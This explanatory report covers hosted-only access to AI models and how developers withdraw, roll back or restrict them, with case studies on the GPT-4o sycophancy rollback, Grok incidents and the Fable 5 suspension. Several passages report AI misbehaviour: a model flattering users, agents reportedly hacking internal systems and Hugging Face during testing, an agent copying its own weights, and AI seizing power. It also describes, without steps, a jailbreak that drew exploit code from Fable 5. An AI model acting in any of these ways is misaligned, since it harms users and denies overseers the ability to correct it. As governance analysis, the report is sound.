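# Hosted-Only Access to AI Models and the Developer's Power to Recall Them

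## Weights, hosting and what a recall consists of

Some of the best-known AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sell their strongest models only as an online service, an arrangement called hosted-only access. Customers use an app or have their own software send requests over the internet, while the model stays in a data centre. Other developers publish their models as files that anyone may download and run.

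A developer that hosts its model can recall it after release, either by withdrawing it from users or by changing how it behaves for them. Unlike a carmaker recalling a car, the developer does not have to get anything back from users. Governance researchers who favour such controlled interfaces, which they call structured access, do so partly because mistakes found late can still be corrected. Correcting them this way depends on custody, meaning physical and technical control over every usable copy of the model.

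### From the question to the answer

A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the system gives useful output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by an international group of experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model on new input, called inference, requires a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips, but no help from the people who trained it.

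When someone asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease, the app sends the question to the developer's servers, along with something that identifies the account. A company's software can send the same question through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests and replies between programs. In a chat app, the developer usually places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's words. Routing software then passes the whole text to a group of machines that already hold the weights in their chips' memory. One chip is rarely enough for a large model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an account of faults in its Claude models in 2025, says the company splits each model across tens of chips or more.

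The server builds the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *DeServe* (2025), a paper on cheaper ways to run models, describes how the text passes through the model's layers, which produce a probability for every token in a fixed dictionary. The server picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the model produces a special token that ends the answer. Claude's servers choose at random among the likelier tokens, so the same question can get different answers. According to *Towards Resource-Efficient Serverless LLM Inference with SLINFER* (2025), the server streams each token as soon as it exists, which is why the user sees the words arrive one after another.

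So the phone receives text but never the weights. Some services also withhold the probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, its list of changes for software developers, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not supply them. Each new question needs a new calculation on the provider's machines, so the provider can decide how to handle it, or whether to handle it at all.

### The levers

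*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. These powers differ a good deal in what they change and how fast they work.

Switching a model off means that the servers stop answering requests for it, while the weights stay unchanged. This can take hours or less. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and announced the same day that it was disabling two models for every customer. Routine retirements take much longer, to give customers time to move their software. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a June 2, 2026 notice for several older image models, with removal set for December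 1.

**Replacing the version behind a name.** Customers request a model by name, and the developer decides which weights that name points to. OpenAI keeps an API name, "chat-latest", for the model currently used in ChatGPT, and it moved the name to a newer version in August, October and November 2026. It encourages businesses to use its regular GPT models in their software instead. A developer can also point a name back to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff began a full return to the earlier version on a Monday, and it took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable during the swap.

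**Changing the system instructions.** OpenAI had already edited the system prompt late on the Sunday night, which reduced the problem before the rollback began. Editing a prompt is quick because it is only text, but it is a clumsy way to steer a model. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped the length of the model's messages. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that wider tests later linked the line to a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed it after four days. The change didn't affect customers who used the model through the API, because an instruction in one product's prompt reaches only that product's users.

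**Adding or tightening a safety classifier.** A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that runs beside the main model and detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. The developer can retrain it without changing the main model. The June order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of the two disabled models. Anthropic trained a new classifier against that technique before the government lifted the order 18 days later. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and that blocked requests go to an older model. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary programming. Changing a classifier is slower than editing a prompt because the developer has to build and test it, but a classifier can target one kind of request and leave most others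 unaffected.

**Limiting speed or features.** A developer can cap how much each customer uses or make the model spend less effort per answer. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium to reduce delays. Users complained that it seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Users may not be told about such limits. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly restricted the model's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy a day after launch, when researchers accused it of sabotage. A partial recall like this can be hard to detect from outside, and even Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints about Claude Code from the usual variation in user feedback.

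A developer can **ban an account** without changing the model for anyone else. The ban can take effect at the next request, because every request has to identify its sender. OpenAI also runs automated checks on some of GPT-6 Astra's longer tasks, and these can stop a single conversation for review. How narrowly a developer can cut off access depends on what it knows about its customers. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

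**Restoring service.** Every measure described above can also be reversed. Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted the order, and Fable 5 was back on the company's own services the next day.

### A ladder of custody

Bengio and colleagues sort models by what outsiders may do with them, from fully closed to fully open. For recall, the location of the usable copies matters more. The table shows a model at increasing distances from its developer.

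| Where the copy runs | Switch off or replace the model | Change classifiers or instructions | Watch use and ban accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud partner's servers | Yes, with the partner's cooperation | Yes, sometimes with a delay | Largely in the partner's hands |
| Customer's connected hardware | Possible while the link and the contract last | Possible over the same link | Limited, since requests stay on the local network |
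| Air-gapped network | Only if the customer does it | Only if the customer installs the change | No |
| Public download | No | Not on existing copies | No |

A cloud partner is a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft that runs another developer's model on its own servers and sells access to it. Amazon does this through a service called Bedrock, part of its cloud division, AWS. AWS's *Data protection* page says that after a developer delivers a model, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the developer's software in accounts that only Amazon's staff can enter. The developer cannot see the logs, customers' prompts or the model's answers there, but under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* policy, Amazon keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for up to 30 days and scans it for abuse.

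Fixes can also reach a partner's copies later. When Anthropic corrected a routing fault in September 2025, the fix had reached its own platforms and Google's cloud by the 16th but was still rolling out on Bedrock. One repair is weak evidence of a general lag, but Anthropic brought Fable 5 back in the same order in the summer of 2026, with its own services first and the cloud partners to follow "as quickly as possible".

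The next step down is to run the model inside the customer's building, and Google sells a version of Gemini for this. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, the model runs on Google-certified hardware inside confidential virtual machines, which are sealed software environments meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading their contents. Requests go to an address on the customer's own network, and the data stays on the premises. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* page describes the hardware as Google-managed. That should give Google a way to update or stop the model, though a weaker one than in its own data centres, because the customer controls the room and the cabling.

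Armed forces and intelligence agencies use air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet, for secret work. A developer cannot send commands to a model running on such a network. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* says that the customer hosts, controls and manages the system and that it needs no link to Google. Anthropic told judges in a court filing that it had no view of its models at the Pentagon and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The developer is left with whatever powers the contract gives it and the ability to withhold the next version.

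Developers have the least power to recall open-weight models, whose weights anyone may copy. Bengio and colleagues write that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Websites that host the files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has already saved the files can keep running them or post them elsewhere. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

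Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update but could not have undone the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove the filters that run beside it. Removing the caution trained into the weights takes more work, but not a great deal. Toh and Jain cite researchers who stripped it from one of Meta's Llama models for less than $200 of computing. A licence does little to replace the lost controls. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points to the alleged military use of Meta's models, which Meta's terms prohibited.

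The same permanence appeals to users, because nobody can take away a model that runs on their own machines. They also don't have to send private data to someone else's server.

### Recalled models still exist

Recalling a model cuts off access to it but normally leaves its weights on the developer's disks. A user would see the same error message if the weights had been deleted. OpenAI could return to the earlier GPT-4o only because it had kept it, and Fable 5 came back because Anthropic still had the weights. Even when a model is withdrawn as dangerous, the developer can keep using the stored copy internally, and an intruder can still try to steal it.

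A recall also does not affect what the model has already produced. Customers keep the answers and code they received before the shutdown, and some of those answers may have been used to train other models.

A developer can lose exclusive control of a model or its abilities in four ways. Partners and customers may hold working copies that the developer cannot reach. Rivals may train their own model on the hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation, to acquire some of its abilities. Thieves or disloyal employees may take the weights. Others may also learn the methods behind the model and train an equally capable one from scratch.

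## The argument that custody keeps mistakes correctable

Developers test models before releasing them, but the tests don't reveal everything the models can do. The machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes his remark to explain why pre-release checks matter so much when a developer publishes a model's weights. A developer that keeps custody of the model can also act on what it learns after release, and the theoretical case for hosted-only access rests on that ability.

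### Lending the tool and keeping the file

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both a file, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He calls this arrangement structured access. It limits how people use the model and includes safeguards against their altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits.

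In his account, a developer who publishes the file cannot take it back, and anyone who receives it can pass it on. This matters because the effects of a technology are hard to forecast, and they can change when other technologies appear or when people become more inclined to misuse it. A model that was reasonable to publish might not be reasonable to publish several months later.

Withholding part of the information doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot. Shevlane concluded that developers can't share enough know-how for the good uses without also sharing enough for the bad ones.

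*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Vetting users works better for hosted models than for downloadable ones, because researchers share downloaded files with one another.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list "inability to rescind model access" among five properties that distinguish open models. They credit open models with spreading power and speeding up science, and complain that closed developers make research harder to reproduce by retiring old versions, so they are not arguing for closed models. They also qualify the closed developer's power, writing that it can restrict or block access "in theory".

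A developer can publish a closed model's weights later, but nobody can close a model once its weights are out. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

### What economists say about keeping options open

Economists had worked out the value of this kind of asymmetry decades earlier, in work on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting a project. In the same year, Claude Henry reached the related result that someone who expects to know more before a later choice should take a less irreversible position today.

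Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. A landowner decides whether to develop a tract now. Developed land stays developed. An owner who holds off chooses again in the second period, by which time the uncertainty has gone, and can pick whichever use has turned out better. An owner who fixes the whole plan today can only pick the use that looks better on average. The gap between them is the option value:

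Option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E is the probability-weighted average over possible futures. The gap is never negative, because choosing after seeing the outcome is at least as good as choosing before. This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk.

The following example applies this argument to AI, using invented numbers. Suppose a developer can publish a model immediately, for a benefit of 14 in the first year, or host it, for a benefit of 10. In the second year, the model turns out to be safe with probability 0.8, and a published copy brings another 14. With probability 0.2 it turns out to be dangerous, and a published copy causes 50 in damage. A developer that hosted the model first can still choose in the second year to publish it or withdraw it, and withdrawing it brings 0.

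Publishing at once is worth 14 + (0.8 × 14) − (0.2 × 50) = 15.2. Hosting first, then deciding once the facts are known, is worth 10 + (0.8 × 14) + (0.2 × 0) = 21.2. But a developer that hosts for a year and learns nothing still faces the same gamble, worth 1.2 on average. Its total is then 11.2, and it would have done better to publish at the start. Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

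Land and software differ in ways that weaken the analogy. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) note in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Some knowledge about a model comes mainly from publishing its weights, because outside researchers need them for several kinds of safety and security work. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment brings new information, so the usual reason to wait no longer applies.

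Waiting can also do lasting damage. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of global warming. Postponing expensive controls avoids an irreversible cost, but the warming continues and may be irreversible too. A hosted model likewise keeps answering requests while its developer learns about it.

### A recall against the clock

If people can get a capability somewhere else, withdrawing one model does little about the harm that depends on it. A simple formula puts this into numbers:

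Harm avoided = s × h × max(0, C − D − R)

Here, s is the share of use that the developer can reach, and h is the harm per month. C, the catch-up time, is the number of months from release until a source outside the developer's control offers the same capability. D is the time until someone notices the fault, and R is the time the developer then takes to act. The "max" makes the result zero if the substitute arrives before the recall.

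The numbers below are illustrative, and the unit of harm is arbitrary (h = 10 throughout).

| Share reached (s) | Catch-up (C), months | Time to notice (D), months | Time to act (R), months | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 25 |

Halving the catch-up time from six months to three removes 60% of the benefit, because the month it takes to notice a fault is subtracted from both, leaving five months and two. Noticing a fault one month sooner adds as much benefit as extending the developer's lead over its rivals by a month (9 units when s is 0.9). A developer has more control over its own monitoring than over its rivals' progress, so the case for custody depends heavily on someone watching for faults.

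A leak can cut C to almost nothing. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days (about 0.4 months) after the hosted release. If noticing a fault takes a month, as in the first row of the table, a recall would have come too late to avoid any of the harm counted here.

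The relevant value of s is the share of harmful use that the developer controls. Someone planning an attack has more reason than most people to obtain a copy the developer can't reach, so a developer might control 90% of ordinary use and much less of the harmful use.

The formula leaves out the harm that the recall itself causes. Honest users lose the model too, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that a shutdown conflicts with the stability that customers and researchers want. It cites milder measures from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), including restricting particular users, features or uses and limiting how often people may use a model. A narrow restriction may prevent somewhat less harm than a shutdown and still be the better choice.

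### Misuse and defects

The formula fits misuse best. Someone who wants help writing malicious code can use any model capable of providing it. Kapoor and colleagues judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase the danger of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. The same test applies to a recall, which can remove only the danger that the withdrawn model adds beyond the available alternatives. That may be very little once an equally capable open-weight model is available.

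A recall can still have some effect when substitutes exist, because they don't reach everybody at the same time. Tse and colleagues note that serving and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A well-funded group could switch soon after such a model appears, while an amateur might have to wait for a smaller version or a cheap hosting service. A recall therefore does more to stop the amateur.

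A defect peculiar to one model is different. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, the harm fell on people who had not gone looking for it. A rival's new model would have done nothing for those who kept using the faulty one. For a defect like this, the limit is how long the faulty version would otherwise have stayed in use. Call that L:

Harm avoided = s × h × max(0, L − D − R)

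If the faulty version would have stayed in service for two years, the other figures in the first row give 0.9 × 10 × 23 = 207. This result is the same whether competitors are three months or three years behind. Substitutes may even make the recall easier, since users can switch to them.

The clearest advantage of custody is that it keeps mistakes correctable. Tse and colleagues observe that a host can send a fix to everyone, whereas a fix to an open-weight model works only where the people running it adopt it. This is a notable concession because a developer of open-weight models helped write the document.

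Some cases fall between defects and misuse. The technique that got around Claude Fable 5's safeguards exploited a weakness in one product, but the harm depended on somebody wanting the capability behind those safeguards. If that person could get the capability from another model, the recall would achieve less, as in any other case of misuse. An AI agent that pursues goals its developer never intended is closer to a defect, because the existence of better-behaved agents does not make it harmless.

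This kind of theory can establish the direction of each quantity's effect. A recall has no value against misuse once D + R is at least C, but that deadline doesn't apply to a peculiar defect. Theory can't supply the quantities, though researchers can try to measure some of them, including catch-up time, and it can't show that hosting is better overall. In the earlier example, publishing immediately would be better if the dangerous outcome did 5 of damage instead of 50 (24.2 against 21.2), and the two choices would be equal at 20. People who disagree about open weights often disagree about how much damage that outcome would do, which theory can't determine.

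### Harm that is over before anyone notices

A recall cannot undo harm already done. In the first row of the table, 10 units of harm occur in the month before anyone notices, with or without custody. If all the harm occurred in that month, a recall would prevent none of it, no matter how far behind competitors were.

The ability to correct mistakes matters most for an AI system powerful enough to cause a permanent catastrophe. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) uses the term "first critical try" for the first moment when such a system could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, safety depends on the system not choosing to do so. Even custody that had been perfect until then would no longer help the developer, since a system that could defeat everyone could presumably also stop its developer from switching it off.

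Carlsmith himself replies that developers still learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe. For example, they might catch a weaker system attempting to seize power and study how it went wrong. More time between failures also helps. If one AI agent escapes from a laboratory six months before another, people have a chance to deal with the first before the second escapes, which they may not have if the escapes are only days apart.

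Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy of building and testing safeguards that let a developer change course after it has built, or even deployed, a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from those its developer intended). Changing course after deployment obviously requires custody of the model.

The disagreement is about whether such lessons are enough. In the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), several readers defended him against the charge that he thinks experiments teach nothing. They argued that Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about superintelligent AI, accepts that experiments teach something but doubts that lessons from systems too weak to kill anyone will carry over well enough to systems that could.

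Another commenter described the problem as one of control, in which a system goes off course faster than its controllers can correct it. He used two lost spacecraft as examples. Controllers lost the Viking lander as soon as they lost their only channel for correcting it. Mars Observer failed after vapour had built up for 11 months without any sensor detecting a problem. Custody protects a developer against a failure like Viking's because it keeps the channel open, but it does not provide a way to detect problems. A model that behaves well until it is strong enough to do otherwise would give its developer no reason to use the channel in time.

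So the objection shows that recall can't be relied on for protection from the worst case, but it is weaker against using recall for the many failures that are gradual, visible and survivable, including those that might serve as warnings.

Tse and colleagues raise another doubt, leaving loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than proprietary release does. But there has been little opportunity to gather such evidence, and their own remark about fixes reaching everyone gives a reason to expect some difference.

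### The copy the developer uses itself

Withdrawing a model from customers does not stop its developer from running it. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson told her, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases.

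Events earlier in the year support this. Axios reports in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents breached internal systems during testing and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Mills attributes that attack to unreleased models, so withholding release did not prevent harm to an outside company.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic used an unreleased system "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. An internal model has far fewer users than a public one, so a fault that only unusual requests would expose might take longer to find.

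Defenders of custody can answer that a developer has more power over its own use than over anyone else's. It can end a test or cut an agent's internet access without asking a customer or a cloud partner. If it had published the weights, it would face the same internal risks plus those from every other copy. This is a good reason to prefer custody to publication, but it offers no reassurance if the developer would find it expensive to stop using the model. The developer would also lose custody if an agent copied its own weights to an outside server, just as it would if someone stole them.

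### A switch that nobody uses

O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the reasons a developer may hesitate to correct a deployed model. A firm that withdraws a product bears the loss itself, while much of the benefit goes to others. It may also doubt that there will be any benefit. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours after the US Defense Department had cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic. When a rival can step in that quickly, refusing a use barely delays it, and executives know this. Employees at both companies told Mills they feared their executives would put profits ahead of safety.

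Developers do sometimes delay models over safety or security concerns. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. Both delays came before release, when no customer had built anything on the model. They show some willingness to give up revenue, but are weaker evidence that a company would withdraw a successful product on its own initiative.

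People also disagree about who should have such a switch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access or update safeguards. Supporters of open models see that as a strength because no single company can then control who uses them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

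Shevlane anticipated this complaint. He replied that publishing a model lets each user do what they like with it but gives them no say over what others do with it. He also doubted that wide availability makes people more equal. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but only the police may use them to make arrests, and an employee can't turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. These points count against the idea that open weights automatically spread power, but they do not show that a private company should decide alone.

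Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the standards for decisions about access. This would also help when a developer is reluctant to take a model offline, since a regulator does not lose customers by doing so. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a government order.

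## Hosted models that have been withdrawn, rolled back or brought back

Developers have recalled hosted models several times since the start of 2025, usually to undo a mistake or retire an old version, and once because the US government ordered it. These cases provide figures for how long it takes someone to notice a fault and how long the developer then takes to act, two delays that limit what a recall can achieve. They also show who makes the decision and how hard it can be to keep that decision in place.

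### A flattering update

OpenAI began rolling out its faulty GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

In a longer account published on May 2, OpenAI traced the fault to training. Part of that training is scoring a model's answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

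The update also passed the checks before release. Automated tests gave good results, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the trial users.

Over the weekend staff monitored how people used the new version while complaints spread. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT was praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. OpenAI first acted on Sunday night, three days into an episode that lasted about five, by editing the system prompt. It began the full rollback on Monday. On Tuesday its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that all free users had the old version back and that paying users were still waiting, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

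Without the rollback, the flattering version of GPT-4o could have stayed in service much longer. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks. If the flattering version had stayed in service until the next update, people would have used it for around 70 days, so the rollback cut that time by over 90%. This is a rough estimate, since OpenAI might have released the next update sooner.

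OpenAI also learned something from the release that its tests had missed. Reversible choices are valuable because they allow this kind of learning. The company said afterwards that it would test for flattery, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat such bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reacted faster to a cruder fault. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, it changed some code around its chatbot Grok, and the change brought a set of discarded instructions back into use. Grok, which answers people publicly on the social network X, was soon calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI disabled the chatbot there after 16 hours and later deleted the old code, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Anyone on X could see those replies. ChatGPT answers one person at a time, so a pattern probably takes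 longer to emerge.

In February 2025, users reading Grok's system prompt, which xAI lets them inspect, found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, told users the company had reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. In May, an employee bypassed xAI's code-review process and made Grok bring up a conspiracy theory about South Africa in unrelated conversations. The chatbot seemed normal again the next day.

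These cases are evidence both for and against custody. A host can correct a model for every user at once, but a single bad update or employee can also make it worse for all of them. None of these changes would have reached someone running a downloaded model.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. It gave no notice period. Willison (2025) explained in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that an account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and that conversations begun with GPT-4o reopened in the new model. OpenAI removed the older models partly to spare people a confusing menu.

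Many users objected immediately. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative writing, role play or emotional support, and found the new model different enough to disrupt what they did. On August 8, about a day after the launch, Altman promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. On August 12 he made it available by default to everyone on a paid plan, but not to free users, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported.

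The protest preserved a model whose faults OpenAI had acknowledged. The April rollback had only returned users to an older version of GPT-4o. Shortly before the GPT-5 launch, the company wrote that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Some users treated it as a romantic partner or their main source of comfort. According to VentureBeat, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and argued that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. He later apologised for saying he hoped the model would die soon.

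But Willison also described how people who already rely on a model for advice can suffer if they lose it without warning, even if its advice is bad. A developer may therefore do some harm whether it removes such a model quickly or waits. OpenAI could do either because it controlled the model, but its paying customers had considerable influence over its choice.

The second removal went more smoothly. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said it had already improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to complaints about the first removal.

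GPT-4o was no longer the default, and OpenAI had restored it only to paying users, so the share among people who could choose it may have been higher than 0.1%. Even 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Willison gives for August 2025 would be 700,000 people, though the number on any one day would be smaller. Still, OpenAI faced a much smaller group than in August, and this time it kept to its decision.

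According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, companies and schools could keep using GPT-4o in Custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for a particular task) a little longer, until April 3. The voice feature did not change, because it runs on a separate model with a similar base.

OpenAI's API followed a different schedule from ChatGPT. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, software developers could still request it through the API, and users could have reached it through another company's app that did so. According to OpenAI's list of deprecations, the company gave notice on November 18, 2025, that February 17, 2026, would be the last day for one version, "chatgpt-4o-latest". That was 91 days' notice, six times as long as ChatGPT users received. Other versions of GPT-4o remained available. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum gives January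 14, 2027, as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, 11 months after it left ChatGPT.

A report that a company has "retired" a model may mean only that the company has removed it from one product. This would matter a great deal if the company had withdrawn the model as dangerous, because anyone wanting to misuse it could have kept using it through the API.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest recall so far began with Mythos, a model that Anthropic introduced in April 2026 and called too dangerous for general release. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic gave access first to 12 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems, and later to dozens more.

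On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and had met no objection.

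Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. They used prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Amazon told Anthropic about the matter, which reached the government on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with the conversation, who said Jassy had also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Axios reported that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

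On Friday officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions because of an unspecified national security threat. The Decoder reports that this deadline came with the written order instead. Anthropic says it received the order at 5:21 p.m. The order used export controls to bar access by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

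The company could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off all of them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to point out that the models would have to come down, Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

A few weeks earlier the government had made a narrower request, asking Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. Anthropic could do this because it had approved each Mythos customer individually. It had no list of approved customers for Fable 5, which it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

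Anthropic acted on the written order in less than five hours, but it depended on others to complete the withdrawal. Amazon's cloud division announced late that night that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic had the power to recall the model but was unwilling to use it. The company complied with the government's order but objected to its "recalling a commercial model" over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying that standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases across the industry. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access. The account of Friday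 comes largely from unnamed people on the two sides, but both sides agree that Anthropic did not withdraw the model voluntarily.

### Whether the recall removed any danger

Anthropic then tested how much of the behaviour in Amazon's report was specific to Fable 5. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. These included its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7.

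The code that exploited a flaw was the more worrying part of the report. All eight models Anthropic lists could reproduce that code: five Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

The recall therefore did little to reduce access to this technique. Other models could already do the same when Fable 5 came out, so the catch-up time was zero, and nobody can recall existing copies of Kimi K2.7. An attacker could have obtained that particular code throughout the suspension.

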